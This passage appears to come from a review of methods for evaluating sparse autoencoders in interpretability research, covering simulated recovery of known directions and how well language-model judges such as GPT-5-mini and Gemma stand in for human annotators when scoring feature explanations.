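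Reconstruction gives the least assurance. In a simulation with 3,200 known, equally common directions in 100 dimensions, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three directions to a cosine above 0.8. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as concepts are in real text, TopK recovered 43% and three other designs recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. All four explained about 71% of the variance. An SAE can thus reconstruct its input fairly accurately with sets that match none of the original categories.

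Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of SAEs, and recommend running the baselines on every new design. Klotz and colleagues' image-editing test already passes a similar check.

### Language models in place of readers

Most of these scores use a language model as the reader, so how much they tell us about people depends on how similarly models and people respond. Jin and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini with three human annotators. Given the same labels, the model's predictions of whether a feature would fire matched the annotators' 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74.

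The first figure can make the model look better than it is, because matching is easy when most answers are "no". The correlation is more informative, and it is lower than the correlation between two language models' scores. When the team replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the type of SAE.

A language model can also do better on the same cases as people and still outscore them. In the survey by Chiaburu and colleagues, Gemma scored 0.66 on the branches feature and 0.88 on the water feature, while participants averaged 0.51 and 0.63. Participants saw the images, whereas Gemma had only captions. Most participants named the right concept, so the harder part for them was predicting how strongly each patch would activate the feature. A language model's score may therefore overstate how well a person could use the same description.

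The choice of language model can affect the score as much as the choice of dictionary. For one SAE, the average score ranged from 0.20 to 0.35 across six versions of Gemma, and the largest version was not the best. Gemma's explanations tended to use generic words, which the team attributes partly to the captions. Shuffling the captions between patches reduced the score to about zero, so the captions do carry information. But if a caption leaves out the detail that a feature responds to, the feature will get a low score even if a person looking at the image would understand it at once.
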